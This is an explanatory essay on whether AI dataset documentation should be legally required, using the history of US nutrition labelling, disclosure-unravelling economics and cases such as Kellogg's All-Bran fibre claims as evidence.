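# Mandatory food labels, voluntary disclosure and the case for requiring AI dataset documentation

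## The question, and why sellers might or might not disclose without a law

A nutrition label is a table on a food package that lists the calories, fat, sugar, salt and other nutrients in a serving. Most packaged food in the United States has had to carry one in a standard format, the Nutrition Facts panel, since 1994. Dataset documentation is a written account of where a collection of data came from, what it contains, how its makers processed it, what uses they intended and what its limits are. It matters mainly to people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems from data that someone else collected. Researchers began proposing voluntary formats for it around 2018. The European Union has required parts of it since 2025, and California since 2026.

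The comparison between the two comes from the designers of the dataset tools themselves. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, took over the food panel's name, its standard layout and even its talk of ingredients. They treated the panel as the best-studied label there is, and cited surveys in which more than 80% of consumers reported looking at it when choosing food and about a third had stopped buying a product because of what they read there. Most research, they concluded, found the panel beneficial, though some economists doubted that the benefits justified the cost. (The other well-known proposal of that year, Datasheets for Datasets, took its model from computer hardware.)

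Food companies print the nutrition panel because Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring it. Holland and colleagues modelled their dataset tool on the panel but made it voluntary, and they deliberately gave no particular group the job of filling it in. The panel's record may therefore support a law on dataset documentation more than it supports their voluntary tool. How far it supports either depends on whether the panel's results came from its format, the legal requirement, or something peculiar to food.

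### Training data, and why its faults are hard to see

Training data is the set of examples from which an AI model learns, such as sentences, photographs or records of past decisions. A developer adjusts the model until its output follows the patterns in these examples. The large models behind chatbots and image generators need so many examples that developers take them mostly from the web. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) lists news, social media and encyclopedias among the sources, along with text generated by other models and smaller collections compiled by hand.

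Universities, companies and volunteer groups make datasets, and many publish them on online repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. Other developers then train models on these datasets, or merge them with others and publish the mixture. Most of these developers had no part in collecting the data.

Faults in a dataset carry over into the models trained on it. Holland and colleagues give the example of facial recognition systems that work unevenly across skin shades because the photographs used to train them were unrepresentative. Someone reusing a dataset will rarely notice such a gap by opening the file, since the file shows only what was collected. The file also lacks any record of how people collected the data or whether those it describes agreed. The most common format for tables of data, a plain text file with commas between the values, has no place to describe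 what the columns mean or how to check them. Faults are even harder to find in very large datasets, because nobody can read through billions of items, and in merged ones. Longpre and colleagues describe "datasets-of-datasets" that combine hundreds of earlier collections and often lose the record of where each came from.

A fault in a dataset can affect the models trained on it. LAION-5B was among the most widely used datasets on Hugging Face for training text-to-image models, and it was taken down only after reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Developers who had already trained on it could not simply remove the material from their models. According to Longpre and colleagues, the methods available in 2024 for making a trained model forget part of its data had limited reliability.

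Checking data before building a model was not a settled habit either. In an anonymous online survey by Holland and colleagues, 47% of respondents reported doing some analysis of their data before they built a model, and 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practice for it. An open survey is weak evidence about the whole field, but this one is consistent with the other evidence. A shopper buying a sealed packet of biscuits is in a similar position, because nobody can taste how much saturated fat a biscuit contains.

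### Coverage, accuracy and effect

Mandatory disclosure is information that a law requires a producer or developer to publish. Voluntary disclosure is information that they publish by choice, under a norm or under a code without legal force. Standardised disclosure gives the same items in the same units and order for every product, so that readers can compare products line by line. Mandatory and standardised disclosure arrived together on American food packages, so it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other. But either can exist without the other. California's law requires a summary of training data and leaves its form largely open, while a voluntary scheme can use a strict template.

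Any label, compulsory or not, raises three separate questions. Is it there? Is it accurate? Does it change anything?

Coverage is the share of products, datasets or models that carry the label, and a law does not guarantee high coverage. *Disclosing Nutritional Information to Reduce Chronic Diseases*, a case study by the Transparency Policy Project last updated in 2022, reports that the 1990 food law exempted nearly half of consumers' food purchases, including restaurant meals and fresh meat. Accuracy depends on whether anyone checks the label against the contents and on what happens to a producer whose label is wrong.

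The effect is harder to measure, because a label can change what shoppers buy or what producers make. *Consumer Information and Labeling*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (USDA ERS), says a mandatory label may help people choose food that suits them, push suppliers to change their products, or mislead people who do not understand it. The service's magazine, Amber Waves (2007), suggested that labels may at first affect manufacturers' production decisions more than consumers' choices. If so, the surveys that impressed Holland and colleagues measured the smaller part of the effect, since they asked shoppers what they read and bought.

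Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if every dataset on a repository had a documentation page, the pages could be false, or they could be accurate but unread.

### Unravelling

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that a disclosure law is needed. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, disputed the argument that the law should require disclosure because sellers mislead buyers by withholding information that would cost almost nothing to give. His example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller says that the box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would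 have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller does best to state the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one but may not misreport any. The buyer suspects that anything concealed is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to report everything. The prediction, now called unravelling, is that good sellers disclose, buyers take silence as bad news, and nearly all sellers end up disclosing without a law.

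A small market shows how the mechanism works and where it stops when disclosure has a cost. Five sellers offer one product each, with qualities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers know this range but cannot tell undisclosed products apart. They pay a price equal to the quality they expect, so a seller who discloses gets the product's true quality, and a seller who stays silent gets the average quality of all undisclosed products. Disclosure costs a seller 0.75.

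At first nobody discloses and every product sells for 3. The seller of product 5 can do better by disclosing, which brings in 5 less 0.75, or 4.25. The average of the remaining four products is then 2.5, so the seller of product 4 faces the same choice but would now get only 2.5 without disclosing.

| Seller's quality | Qualities in the silent group | Price if silent | Price if disclosed, less cost | Choice |
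|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 4.25 | discloses |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | 3.25 | discloses |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 2.25 | discloses |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | stays silent |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1.50 | 0.25 | stays silent |

The process ends with products 5, 4 and 3 disclosed. Products 2 and 1 stay undisclosed and sell at 1.5 each. The seller of product 2 would gain only 0.5 by disclosing, which is less than the cost. In general, when products 1 to *k* are undisclosed, the seller of product *k* gains *k* − (*k* + 1)/2, or (*k* − 1)/2, by disclosing, and does so if that exceeds the cost. If disclosure were free, the seller of product 2 would also disclose, and buyers could infer that the remaining undisclosed product was product 1. At a cost of 1.25, only the sellers of products 5 and 4 disclose, and above 2 none do.

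A law that forced the last two sellers to disclose would leave total revenue unchanged, since buyers would pay 2 and 1 instead of 1.5 twice, but the two sellers would spend a further 1.5 between them. Even the three who disclosed by choice spent money only to move revenue from one seller to another. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, found more generally that when disclosure is costly, a free market produces more of it than is good for society, and that the government should, if anything, subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that his results seem to depend on special features of his model, in particular that nobody in it can misrepresent quality.

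The five-product market also assumes that qualities never change. Suppose the seller of product 1 could raise its quality to 2. Without a law, buyers would keep paying 1.5 if the seller didn't disclose the improvement, and disclosing it would bring in only 1.25. Under the law, the same improvement raises the price from 1 to 2. A mandate can therefore give the worst producers their only reason to reformulate, even though it looks like pure waste when products are fixed.

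### What the prediction needs

The unravelling prediction is only about coverage, and it rests on the assumption that disclosures are accurate. Grossman assumed that buyers could check any statement afterwards at no cost, as they can by counting the oranges in a box. He contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no third party can easily confirm or refute. When quality is too costly to check or explain, good sellers cannot distinguish themselves by making claims, and they sell at the same price as bad sellers unless they can offer something like a warranty. A laboratory can measure the calories in a biscuit, so a calorie claim is similar to a count of oranges, but a publisher's claim that a dataset is "diverse" is harder to verify and closer to the doctor's claim.

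Full disclosure also requires sellers to know their own quality. *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts Dye's 1985 result that disclosure stays partial if some sellers are uninformed, because those with bad products keep quiet and pass for sellers who do not know. A food company can have its product tested, but the publisher of a scraped dataset may not know what is in it, and a reuser cannot tell whether a silent publisher is uninformed or hiding a problem.

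Voluntary disclosure also depends on the buyer noticing what is missing. Milgrom's result in effect requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also modelled a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and in that case the salesman reports the most favourable items and leaves out the rest. Crowded packaging suggests that this second case is more realistic for food. USDA ERS found in 2022 that 59.3% of milk products and 68.1% of yogurts in the United States carried more than one claim.

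Finally, buyers need to agree on what counts as better. Grossman's proof ranks all possible products by what identical buyers would pay for them, so that "the worst consistent with the statement" has a definite meaning. People who want less fat would rank foods differently from people who want more protein. The difficulty is greater for data, where a collection full of slang may be poor for training a legal assistant but exactly what the developer of a chat program wants.

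In a real market it is hard to tell which of these conditions has failed. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which nearly the only condition that could fail was the buyer's suspicion of silence. One participant, the sender, privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to another, the receiver, or stayed silent. Showing it was free and lying was impossible. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. If unravelling held, receivers would treat silence as a 1 and every sender with a higher number would show it.

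Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were right on average, so withholding was a sensible response. Many receivers were not sceptical enough. Even slight credulity matters, because if receivers guess anything above 2 when a sender is silent, a sender holding a 2 does better to say nothing.

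The failure appeared when receivers lacked repeated feedback on their guesses, so experienced buyers might learn to guess better. That seems unlikely for food and data. Someone who eats an unlabelled biscuit seldom finds out how much saturated fat was in it, and a developer may never trace a model's odd behaviour to one dataset among hundreds.

### What a law could add, and what it could spoil

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the research, Dranove and Jin (2010) rightly treat the failure of unravelling and the case for a mandate as separate questions. Even if some sellers stay silent, forcing them to disclose may not be worth the cost. Grossman concluded that government has no role in encouraging disclosure if it is free, but he told readers to view even that conclusion with "extreme caution" because the theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly.

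He did see one use for a law. If only a few specific facts matter, he reasoned, the buyer can ask for them, and a seller's refusal reveals the answer. But some products, such as houses, can go wrong in so many ways that the buyer doesn't know what to ask. A duty to reveal anything important then saves the seller from certifying every sound beam and pipe. LAION-5B looks like such a case, since few developers would have thought to ask about the material that led to its being taken offline. Such a broad duty can also produce too much disclosure. Grossman pointed to companies issuing new stock under American securities law. Afraid that buyers will sue over something left out, he argued, they disclose so much, some of it irrelevant, that the disclosures no longer reveal much about quality.

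Calories and fat are the few specific facts of Grossman's easier case, so unravelling should be likely in food. The evidence from American shops before nutrition labels became compulsory is mixed. USDA ERS cites a study by Mojduszka and Caswell, who looked at packages in 1992 and 1993 and found optional nutrition labels on almost all salted snacks, cereals, yogurts and margarine spreads, but none on many of the fattier salad dressings. Even the high figures may overstate what sellers would disclose without a law, because Congress had passed the labelling law in 1990 and manufacturers knew by 1992 that labels would become compulsory.

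## Optional nutrition labels in the United States, 1973 to 1990

In January 1973, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the labels on nearly all American food except meat and poultry, issued the format that optional nutrition labels still followed in 1992. Most food companies could choose whether to print a nutrition panel, but those that did had to use the FDA's format. The full panel was compulsory if a company added a nutrient to a food or made a nutrition claim for it. These rules changed little until 1990, so the period provides a long record of what companies disclosed before Congress required anything.

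### The 1973 rule and its trigger

The 1973 panel listed the serving size, the number of servings and the calories, followed by the grams of protein, carbohydrate and fat. It then showed protein and seven vitamins and minerals as percentages of a recommended daily allowance. The emphasis on vitamins came from a fear that Americans were eating too little nutritious food. *Nutrition Labeling*, a 1974 comment in the journal Urban Law Annual, traces the rule to a 1969 White House conference, where speakers presented evidence of malnutrition in at least 30 million people.

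The FDA defined broadly what made a nutrition label mandatory. It explained in the Federal Register (1973), the government's official journal of regulations, that any mention of a vitamin, calories, fat or cholesterol counted as a nutrition claim, as did a general statement that a food was nutritious. A claim in an advertisement counted even if the package made none. Restoring vitamins destroyed by processing counted as adding a nutrient. The FDA would ordinarily decide doubtful cases against the manufacturer, reasoning that a company could easily avoid making claims.

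This rule partly solved a problem that Milgrom later modelled, in which a seller reports the favourable facts and leaves out the rest. A company that wanted to advertise the vitamins in its breakfast drink had to print the calories too. But a company with nothing good to report could still say nothing about nutrition, and the rule made it more burdensome to say anything.

Consumer groups asked the FDA to require the panel on every food. The agency replied that too little was known about the nutrient content of some foods, that some manufacturers lacked the means to analyse theirs, and that it wanted experience with the optional system first. There was almost certainly a legal reason as well, according to the National Academies' *Current Food Labeling*, a chapter of a 1990 report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health. The 1938 food law contained almost nothing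 about nutrition, but it prohibited misleading labels, including those that misled by omitting important facts. The FDA could argue that a label advertising vitamins misled shoppers if it left out the other nutrients, but it would have struggled to argue the same of a label that made no nutrition claim. The trigger therefore covered roughly the foods for which the FDA was confident it could legally require a panel.

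The FDA expected shoppers to use the panel to compare products and check claims. The historian Xaq Frohlich, writing in Time in 2024, describes the panel as an incentive for companies to make healthier food. The FDA agreed that serving sizes should be uniform, but it left industry and consumers to settle them together and promised to step in only if they failed. Some small manufacturers of enriched foods could not yet meet the labelling requirements that adding nutrients triggered, so the FDA offered them temporary exemptions to keep them from having to take the nutrients out.

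### How much food carried a panel

By 1990 about 60% of the packaged products that the FDA regulated had nutrition labelling, according to the National Academies chapter, as did more than 35% of packaged meat and poultry, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulated under a similar policy. *Food Labeling Regulations Changing*, a 1991 article by Frazao and Lynch for a USDA magazine, gives the same 60% and a range of 30 to 50% for processed meat and poultry. Overall, almost half of all packaged food had no nutrition labelling. Most fresh fruit, vegetables, meat, fish and eggs had none either, and neither did restaurant meals.

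The lower figure for meat may be partly due to USDA's stricter checks. USDA approved every label before a product went on sale and required data to support any nutrient figures, whereas the FDA approved nothing in advance and had no general power to demand such data. The National Academies chapter suggests that USDA's demands may have discouraged some producers from volunteering information but may have made the figures they did print more reliable. If so, stricter checking improved accuracy but reduced coverage. Any voluntary scheme runs this risk, because producers who dislike the checks can leave the label off.

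Even the 60% figure overstates voluntary disclosure, because it includes every panel that the trigger made compulsory. The Institute of Medicine did not separate the two kinds, so the size of the overstatement is unknown, but it was probably large. Federal recipes for some staple foods, such as enriched bread, required added nutrients, which obliged manufacturers to print a panel. Makers of fortified breakfast cereals also had to print one, as did companies that advertised a food as low in calories or rich in protein, although those companies had chosen to make the claim.

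Unravelling had therefore stopped well short of full disclosure after some fifteen years. Cost may be one reason. Companies told the FDA in 1973 that changing a label's printing plate cost between $200 and $1,000, not counting staff time and wasted stock, and they also had to pay for laboratory analysis. These costs could deter a small firm but were trivial for a national brand. A more likely reason seems to be that the makers of many unlabelled foods did not expect shoppers to think worse of their products for lacking a nutrition panel.

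### What went wrong in the 1980s

Industry and consumers never agreed on uniform serving sizes. The FDA proposed a procedure for setting them in 1974 but did not finish the rule, and manufacturers kept choosing their own. Some chose small servings to make their nutrition figures look better. A 12-ounce can of soda might list two 6-ounce servings, though most people would drink the whole can. Serving sizes also differed between similar foods, so shoppers could not use the panel to compare products as intended.

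By the 1980s researchers had linked heart disease, some cancers and other chronic illnesses to diets with too much fat, cholesterol and salt, but the nutrition panel still gave most of its space to vitamins that few Americans lacked. Sodium became a required line in 1984, while saturated fat, cholesterol and fibre remained optional. The 1973 rules discouraged companies from disclosing saturated fat and cholesterol, because a label that listed them had to add that the information was for people following a doctor's advice. The FDA had stopped enforcing this requirement some years before 1990. The panel's percentages used daily allowances based on scientific advice from 1968, which the scientists responsible had since revised three times.

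These failures have different causes. Companies could shrink the servings on their labels because the FDA had not set serving sizes, and a stricter format would have stopped them even if the panel had stayed optional. The FDA itself was responsible for the outdated list of nutrients, and a compulsory panel with the same list would have put the wrong information on every package.

Claims on the front of the package added to the confusion. Companies used "lite" to describe a food's colour, taste, texture, fat, salt or breading. Frazao and Lynch point out that a product could be "low in cholesterol" but high in saturated fat. By 1989 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, was complaining that shoppers needed to be "linguists, scientists, and mind readers" to understand many labels. Frohlich argues that the 1973 panel may have done more harm than good, because it cleared the way for companies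 to promote food with dubious health claims.

### All-Bran and the defence of looser rules

For most of this period a company could print how much fibre a cereal contained, but the 1973 rule made it unlawful for a label to suggest that a food could prevent or treat a disease. In October 1984 the cereal company Kellogg openly broke this rule. With the cooperation of the National Cancer Institute, a federal research body, it began a campaign for All-Bran that cited the institute's advice on fibre and cancer. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes tight advertising rules, reports in *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* that the FDA first threatened to seize the cereal as an unapproved drug. The agency backed down after the cancer institute and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, defended Kellogg. Other cereal makers soon advertised their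 own fibre.

In *Health Claims in Advertising and Labeling*, the FTC economists Ippolito and Mathios (1989) treated health claims in cereal advertising as a natural experiment. They used each brand's market share and fibre content to calculate how much fibre the average ounce of cereal contained. The average did not rise from 1978 to 1984, while government bodies and the press were publicising the possible link between fibre and cancer, but it rose by 7% from 1985 to 1987. They estimated that the advertising had led about 2 million more households to eat high-fibre cereal. They also cited FDA surveys in which the share of people who named fibre, bran or whole grains as a possible protection against cancer rose from 9% in 1984 to 32% in 1986.

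The campaign seems to have reached people whom official advice had missed. Mathios and Ippolito report in *Health Claims in Food Advertising and Labeling*, a later chapter for USDA, that awareness of the link among people with less than a high school education rose from 1.1% to 18% between 1984 and 1986. Manufacturers also put more fibre in new cereals. Excluding children's cereals, those launched between 1985 and 1987 averaged 3.59 grams of fibre an ounce, compared with 1.99 grams for those launched in the previous seven years.

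The change in what people ate was small. Fibre rose 7%, from 1.64 to 1.75 grams an ounce, at a time when the cancer institute recommended 20 to 30 grams a day. There was no comparable market without the advertising, so the evidence that advertising caused the change is mainly its timing. Ippolito and Mathios looked for other events that might explain the shift and found none they thought important. They acknowledged limits on how far the result would apply to other foods. Kellogg could cite a respected public authority, and the first company to defy a ban has good reason to choose a claim it can defend.

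Their study also tests unravelling directly, because no rule required cereal makers to disclose fibre. In 1988 they checked the labels of 58 cereals against measurements that Consumers Union, a testing organisation, had made two years earlier. Thirty-five labels gave the fibre content. Of the 23 cereals whose labels did not, 21 had no more than a trace of fibre. The two exceptions were an imported muesli with no nutrition label at all and a granola with one gram of fibre per serving. A shopper who assumed that a cereal had no fibre if its label didn't list any would almost always have been right.

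This is close to what Grossman's theory predicts, in a market that met his conditions unusually well. A laboratory can measure fibre, and federal law prohibited false figures. All but one of the 58 cereals already carried a nutrition panel, so adding a line cost little. An expensive advertising campaign had just given shoppers a reason to want more fibre. Few of the cereals Consumers Union bought in the spring of 1986 listed fibre, though a smaller survey from 1985 suggests that the highest-fibre brands already did. Ippolito and Mathios thought the advertising might have completed a process already under way, but they lacked the earlier labels to prove it.

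The cereal study is a good argument against banning truthful health claims, but a weaker one against requiring a nutrition panel, since a package can carry both the claims and the panel.

### The conditions for a national law

Earlier attempts to reform food labels had failed, although three federal agencies held hearings in 1979 and members of Congress introduced bills throughout the following decade. Two reports then made the old nutrition panel much harder to defend by setting out the evidence connecting diet with chronic disease: the Surgeon General's 1988 report on nutrition and health, and the National Research Council's *Diet and Health* in 1989. According to the National Academies' *Nutrition Labeling*, the summary of a report by the Institute of Medicine, these two reports led to renewed efforts at reform. The health department and USDA had commissioned the Institute's report in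 1989 and told its committee to use the two earlier reports as its scientific basis.

By June 1988 ten states were reportedly examining food health claims for prosecution under their own deception laws, and the national association of state attorneys general had urged the FDA to restore its ban. The FDA's retreat over All-Bran had given companies more freedom at the federal level but had made their position in the states less certain, since a company that sold the same package nationwide now had to consider what each state might object to.

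Food companies therefore had their own reason to want a federal law. During the debate in Congress, they complained about the array of state and local rules and said they would support a law only if it made the rules uniform nationwide, as the Institute of Medicine's *Food Labeling* (1992) recounts. Many advocates of better labels opposed uniformity because it would prevent states from requiring more than the federal government did.

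The cost of the differences between states is unclear. When the Institute of Medicine later studied six areas of labelling law for the FDA, it found no adequate published figures and had to rely on informal conversations with manufacturers and trade associations. In those areas, most states did not name any rule of their own that they feared losing. The study did not cover nutrition panels or health claims, where the disputes of the 1980s had been sharpest, so it does not show how heavy the burden of differing state rules was there. Companies may have worried more about future state rules than about those already in force.

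The food industry had asked for uniform rules on both labelling and food safety. Congress made the labelling rules uniform, left the states' safety requirements in place, and required a nutrition panel on most packaged food. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 8 November 1990.

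## The 1990 Act and the standard panel

In July 1990, almost four months before President Bush signed the *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990*, the FDA proposed its own rule requiring nutrition labels on most packaged food. Its power to make such a rule under the 1938 food law was doubtful. In its later rule on the panel's content and format, the FDA explained that Congress legislated to strengthen the agency's authority and to avoid long litigation. Under the Act, a food is misbranded, and so unlawful to sell, unless its label carries nutrition information. Most companies could no longer avoid the panel by saying nothing about nutrition.

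### What the Act requires

The label must give a serving size, the number of servings in the package, the total calories and the calories from fat. It must also give the amounts of total fat, saturated fat, cholesterol, sodium, total carbohydrates, complex carbohydrates, sugars, dietary fibre and protein. The Act defined a serving as the amount people customarily eat, expressed in a household measure such as a cup, and required the FDA, rather than manufacturers, to set the standards.

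The list included complex carbohydrates, but almost everyone who commented on the point told the FDA that laboratories had no adequate way to measure them as the agency had defined them. The FDA replaced them with an optional line, "other carbohydrate", which a company calculates by subtracting fibre and sugars from the total. The Act lets the FDA add or remove nutrients by regulation, so it did not have to ask Congress. The FDA also limited what companies could add to the panel, since extra lines might distract shoppers from the required ones.

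The Act also regulated claims elsewhere on the package. Companies may describe a nutrient with words such as "low", "light" and "high" only as the FDA defines them. If a food has enough fat to raise the risk of disease, a company that advertises it as low in cholesterol must print the fat content beside the claim, in type at least half as large. A claim that a nutrient affects a disease needs significant agreement among scientific experts. Congress told the FDA to examine several such claims, including the link between fibre and cancer that Kellogg had advertised on All-Bran. Congress also provided that a permitted disease claim does not by itself make a food a drug, which removed the FDA's earlier ground for threatening to seize the cereal. Some brand names in use before 25 October 1989 were exempt from the new definitions.

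Restaurants did not have to provide nutrition information, and shops did not have to provide it for ready-to-eat food prepared on the premises. Retailers were exempt if their total sales were $500,000 a year or less, or if their food sales to consumers were $50,000 or less. They lost the exemption if they made a nutrition claim or volunteered nutrition information, so the 1973 trigger still applied to the smallest sellers. Fresh produce and raw fish had a separate voluntary programme. The Act did not cover meat and poultry, but USDA chose to adopt rules consistent with the FDA's, according to two former FDA officials, Taylor and Wilkening (2008), in *How the Nutrition Food Label Was Developed, Part 1*.

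The Act gave the food industry the uniform rules it had asked for. No state may require nutrition labelling on packaged food that differs from the federal version, though a state may petition for an exception and may enforce the federal rules itself after notifying the FDA. The Act exempted restaurants from the panel but left states free to regulate them, and several states and cities later required chain restaurants to post calories. In 2010 Congress extended this requirement nationwide to chains with 20 or more locations. The FDA's rules for these chains took effect in 2018 (*Disclosing Nutritional Information to Reduce Chronic Diseases*).

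Finally, the Act directed the government to teach consumers about the label and why it mattered. According to Taylor and Wilkening, the expectation of this education was critical to the panel's design. The FDA planned to spend up to $3 million on it over five years, plus more than 50 person-years of staff time. It admitted that it and USDA could not educate the public adequately on their own. By comparison, it expected companies to spend $518 million on printing new labels.

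### From signature to shelf

Congress gave the FDA one year to propose detailed rules and two years to finish them. If the agency missed the second deadline, its proposals would automatically become final. The FDA published most of its proposals on 27 November 1991 but missed the deadline of 8 November 1992, so they became final rules. On 6 January 1993 the agency revoked them and issued revised rules.

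In *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), the FDA reported that it had reviewed more than 40,000 comments in the previous year. It credited the automatic default, known as the "hammer", with pushing everyone involved to settle their disagreements. The agency's record supports this, since its 1974 proposal on serving sizes had no such default and never became a rule.

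Companies were due to comply by 8 May 1993, but the Act allowed the FDA to delay this by up to a year in case of "undue economic hardship". Before Congress passed the Act, the FDA's only public estimate of the cost was $315 million, but by late 1991 its estimate was $1.5 billion. Laboratories and printers could not easily serve about 17,000 food companies at once, and many companies held large stocks of old labels. One trade association surveyed 37 of its members and found that they would have to throw away 1.5 billion labels under the 1993 date, but only 150 million if they had another year.

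The FDA therefore postponed the start to 8 May 1994. It had estimated that a year's delay would save $835 million and reduce the benefits only from $3.6 billion to $3.4 billion. By these figures, more than half the cost of the requirements came from the tight deadline.

### How the FDA chose the format

The Act required a format that people could easily understand and that showed how a food fitted into "a total daily diet". The FDA tested possible designs in two experiments, with 1,560 and 1,232 shoppers. Food trade associations ran another study with 5,600 people. Participants compared products, judged whether a food was high in a particular nutrient, or worked out how many servings would meet a daily requirement.

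The simplest tables worked best for comparing products, and the old panel did well. Words such as "high" and "low" caused mistakes because shoppers overlooked real differences between products that carried the same word. But the old panel did badly when people had to judge a food against a whole day's diet. People did better at this when the label gave each nutrient as a percentage of a daily amount or described it in words. Adding a list of recommended daily amounts did not help.

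Percentages therefore seemed the best compromise, but people took longer to compare products and made more mistakes when the label showed grams and percentages in adjacent columns. The problem disappeared when the designers put the grams directly after the nutrient's name and gave the percentages their own column, which is how the panel looks today.

The FDA gave little weight to the formats people said they preferred. When shoppers saw several designs side by side, they usually chose the one with the most information, even though they often performed worse with it. Relying on opinion surveys would probably have produced a less useful label.

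The nutritionist Marion Nestle (2013), in *FDA's research on food labels*, argued that people understood none of the label designs very well and that the FDA picked the one they understood "least poorly". A 1998 study by Levy and Fein, summarised by the FDA, supports part of this criticism. In it, 78% of participants compared two products accurately, but only 20% could calculate what a single food contributed to a daily diet, even though the panel gave the context Congress had asked for.

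### Why the percentage depends on the serving size

Suppose a cup of canned soup contains 480 milligrams of sodium. Few shoppers know whether that is a lot. The panel answers the question by comparing it with a Daily Value, a reference amount for one day, which the FDA set for each nutrient in *Food Labeling; Reference Daily Intakes and Daily Reference Values* (1993). The 1993 value for sodium was 2,400 milligrams, so the percentage is:

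480 ÷ 2,400 = 0.20, or 20%

The FDA's rule of thumb is that 5% or less is low and 20% or more is high, so this soup is high in sodium.

If the manufacturer could declare half a cup as the serving, the panel would show 240 milligrams and 10%, and the soup would no longer count as high. Someone who ate a whole cup would still get 480 milligrams. Percentages are useful for comparison only if sellers cannot choose the serving size, so the standard servings were as important as the percentages.

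Percentages also help people compare different nutrients. Five grams of saturated fat is 25% of its Daily Value of 20 grams, while 100 milligrams of sodium is only about 4% of its Daily Value, a difference that a shopper could miss by looking only at the numbers 5 and 100. The percentages can also change when the FDA revises a Daily Value. In 2016 it lowered the value for sodium to 2,300 milligrams, which raised the figure for the soup from 20% to 21% without any change in the recipe.

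### Expected costs and benefits

In its *Regulatory Impact Analysis of the Final Rules to Amend the Food Labeling Regulations* (1993), the FDA estimated that the rules would cost between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion over 20 years, depending mostly on how often companies retested their products. Government work would cost another $163 million. The FDA expected 60% of products to need only partial testing, at $723 each instead of $1,785 for a full test, because companies had already tested them for some nutrients.

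The FDA expected benefits of $4.4 billion to $26.5 billion and about 12,600 fewer deaths. In an earlier experiment, the Giant supermarket chain had put markers on its Washington shelves beside foods low in fat, salt, cholesterol or calories. Over two years, sales of the marked foods rose 4 to 8% more than sales of the same foods in Baltimore, where there were no markers. The FDA used these results to estimate how shoppers would change their diets, then estimated how much cancer and heart disease those changes would prevent and what people would pay to avoid the risk of death.

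This was a weak basis for such a large estimate. Shoppers can spot a healthier product by its shelf marker, but with the panel they have to find it themselves. The FDA also left reformulation out of its published figures, though it may have been the label's main effect. The agency itself believed that the costs and benefits of reformulation would be significant, and it regarded healthier products as one of the Act's purposes.

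*Retrospective Analysis of the Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act*, by Williams, Marlow and Archer, is among the sharpest criticisms of the estimate, though Williams was one of the people responsible for that estimate. He was a senior FDA official when the agency prepared its analysis, which names him as its contact. The three wrote the review for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is generally sceptical of regulation. According to the review, FDA economists built their model quickly, and government nutrition experts refused to help because they thought the exercise was pointless. The review also cites a later trial of about 50,000 women, which found that a diet lower in fat did not reduce breast or colorectal cancer. This seriously undermines the part of the FDA's estimate that relied on a reduction in cancer from people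 eating less fat.

The review is less convincing about costs. Williams and colleagues say the true cost was "probably an order of magnitude larger" than the estimate, but give no calculation or source. They also cite the draft figures from 1991 rather than the final ones.

Their broader objection is that the compulsory panel takes up space on the package and discourages companies from experimenting with better labels. Yet they also report that the share of new food products with voluntary health or nutrition claims rose from 25% in 2001 to 43% in 2010, while the panel was compulsory. The panel did not stop companies from making voluntary claims, though they might have tried other kinds of label without it.

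### Coverage after 1994

The law's clearest effect was on coverage. In 1990, about 60% of FDA-regulated packaged products carried a nutrition panel. *Transparency in Food Labeling* (2016), a report by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the panel as present on "virtually all" American food packaging. *Disclosing Nutritional Information to Reduce Chronic Diseases* says much the same of processed food in 1994. These are general descriptions, not survey results, so they don't give an exact compliance rate. But the increase is large enough to leave little doubt that the law caused it. Many companies that had declined to print an optional panel for 17 years printed one once it was required.

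The result looks different as a share of all food, because nearly half of what consumers bought was exempt. But an exemption can cover many products without affecting much of what people eat. The FDA calculated that small firms' products selling fewer than 500,000 units a year made up 59% of all food products but only about 2% of the American diet. It considered letting these firms estimate average nutrient levels instead of meeting its stricter accuracy rules. The agency estimated that this would have saved $235 million to $600 million in testing with almost no loss of benefits, but it did not include the change in the final rules.

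### How slowly the panel changed

The FDA could update the panel without a new law, but it took years to do so. Trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, became a required line only in 2006. *Disclosing Nutritional Information to Reduce Chronic Diseases* dates scientists' knowledge of its dangers to the 1970s. Even if the evidence became persuasive only later, shoppers used the compulsory panel for nearly twelve years before it had to list trans fat.

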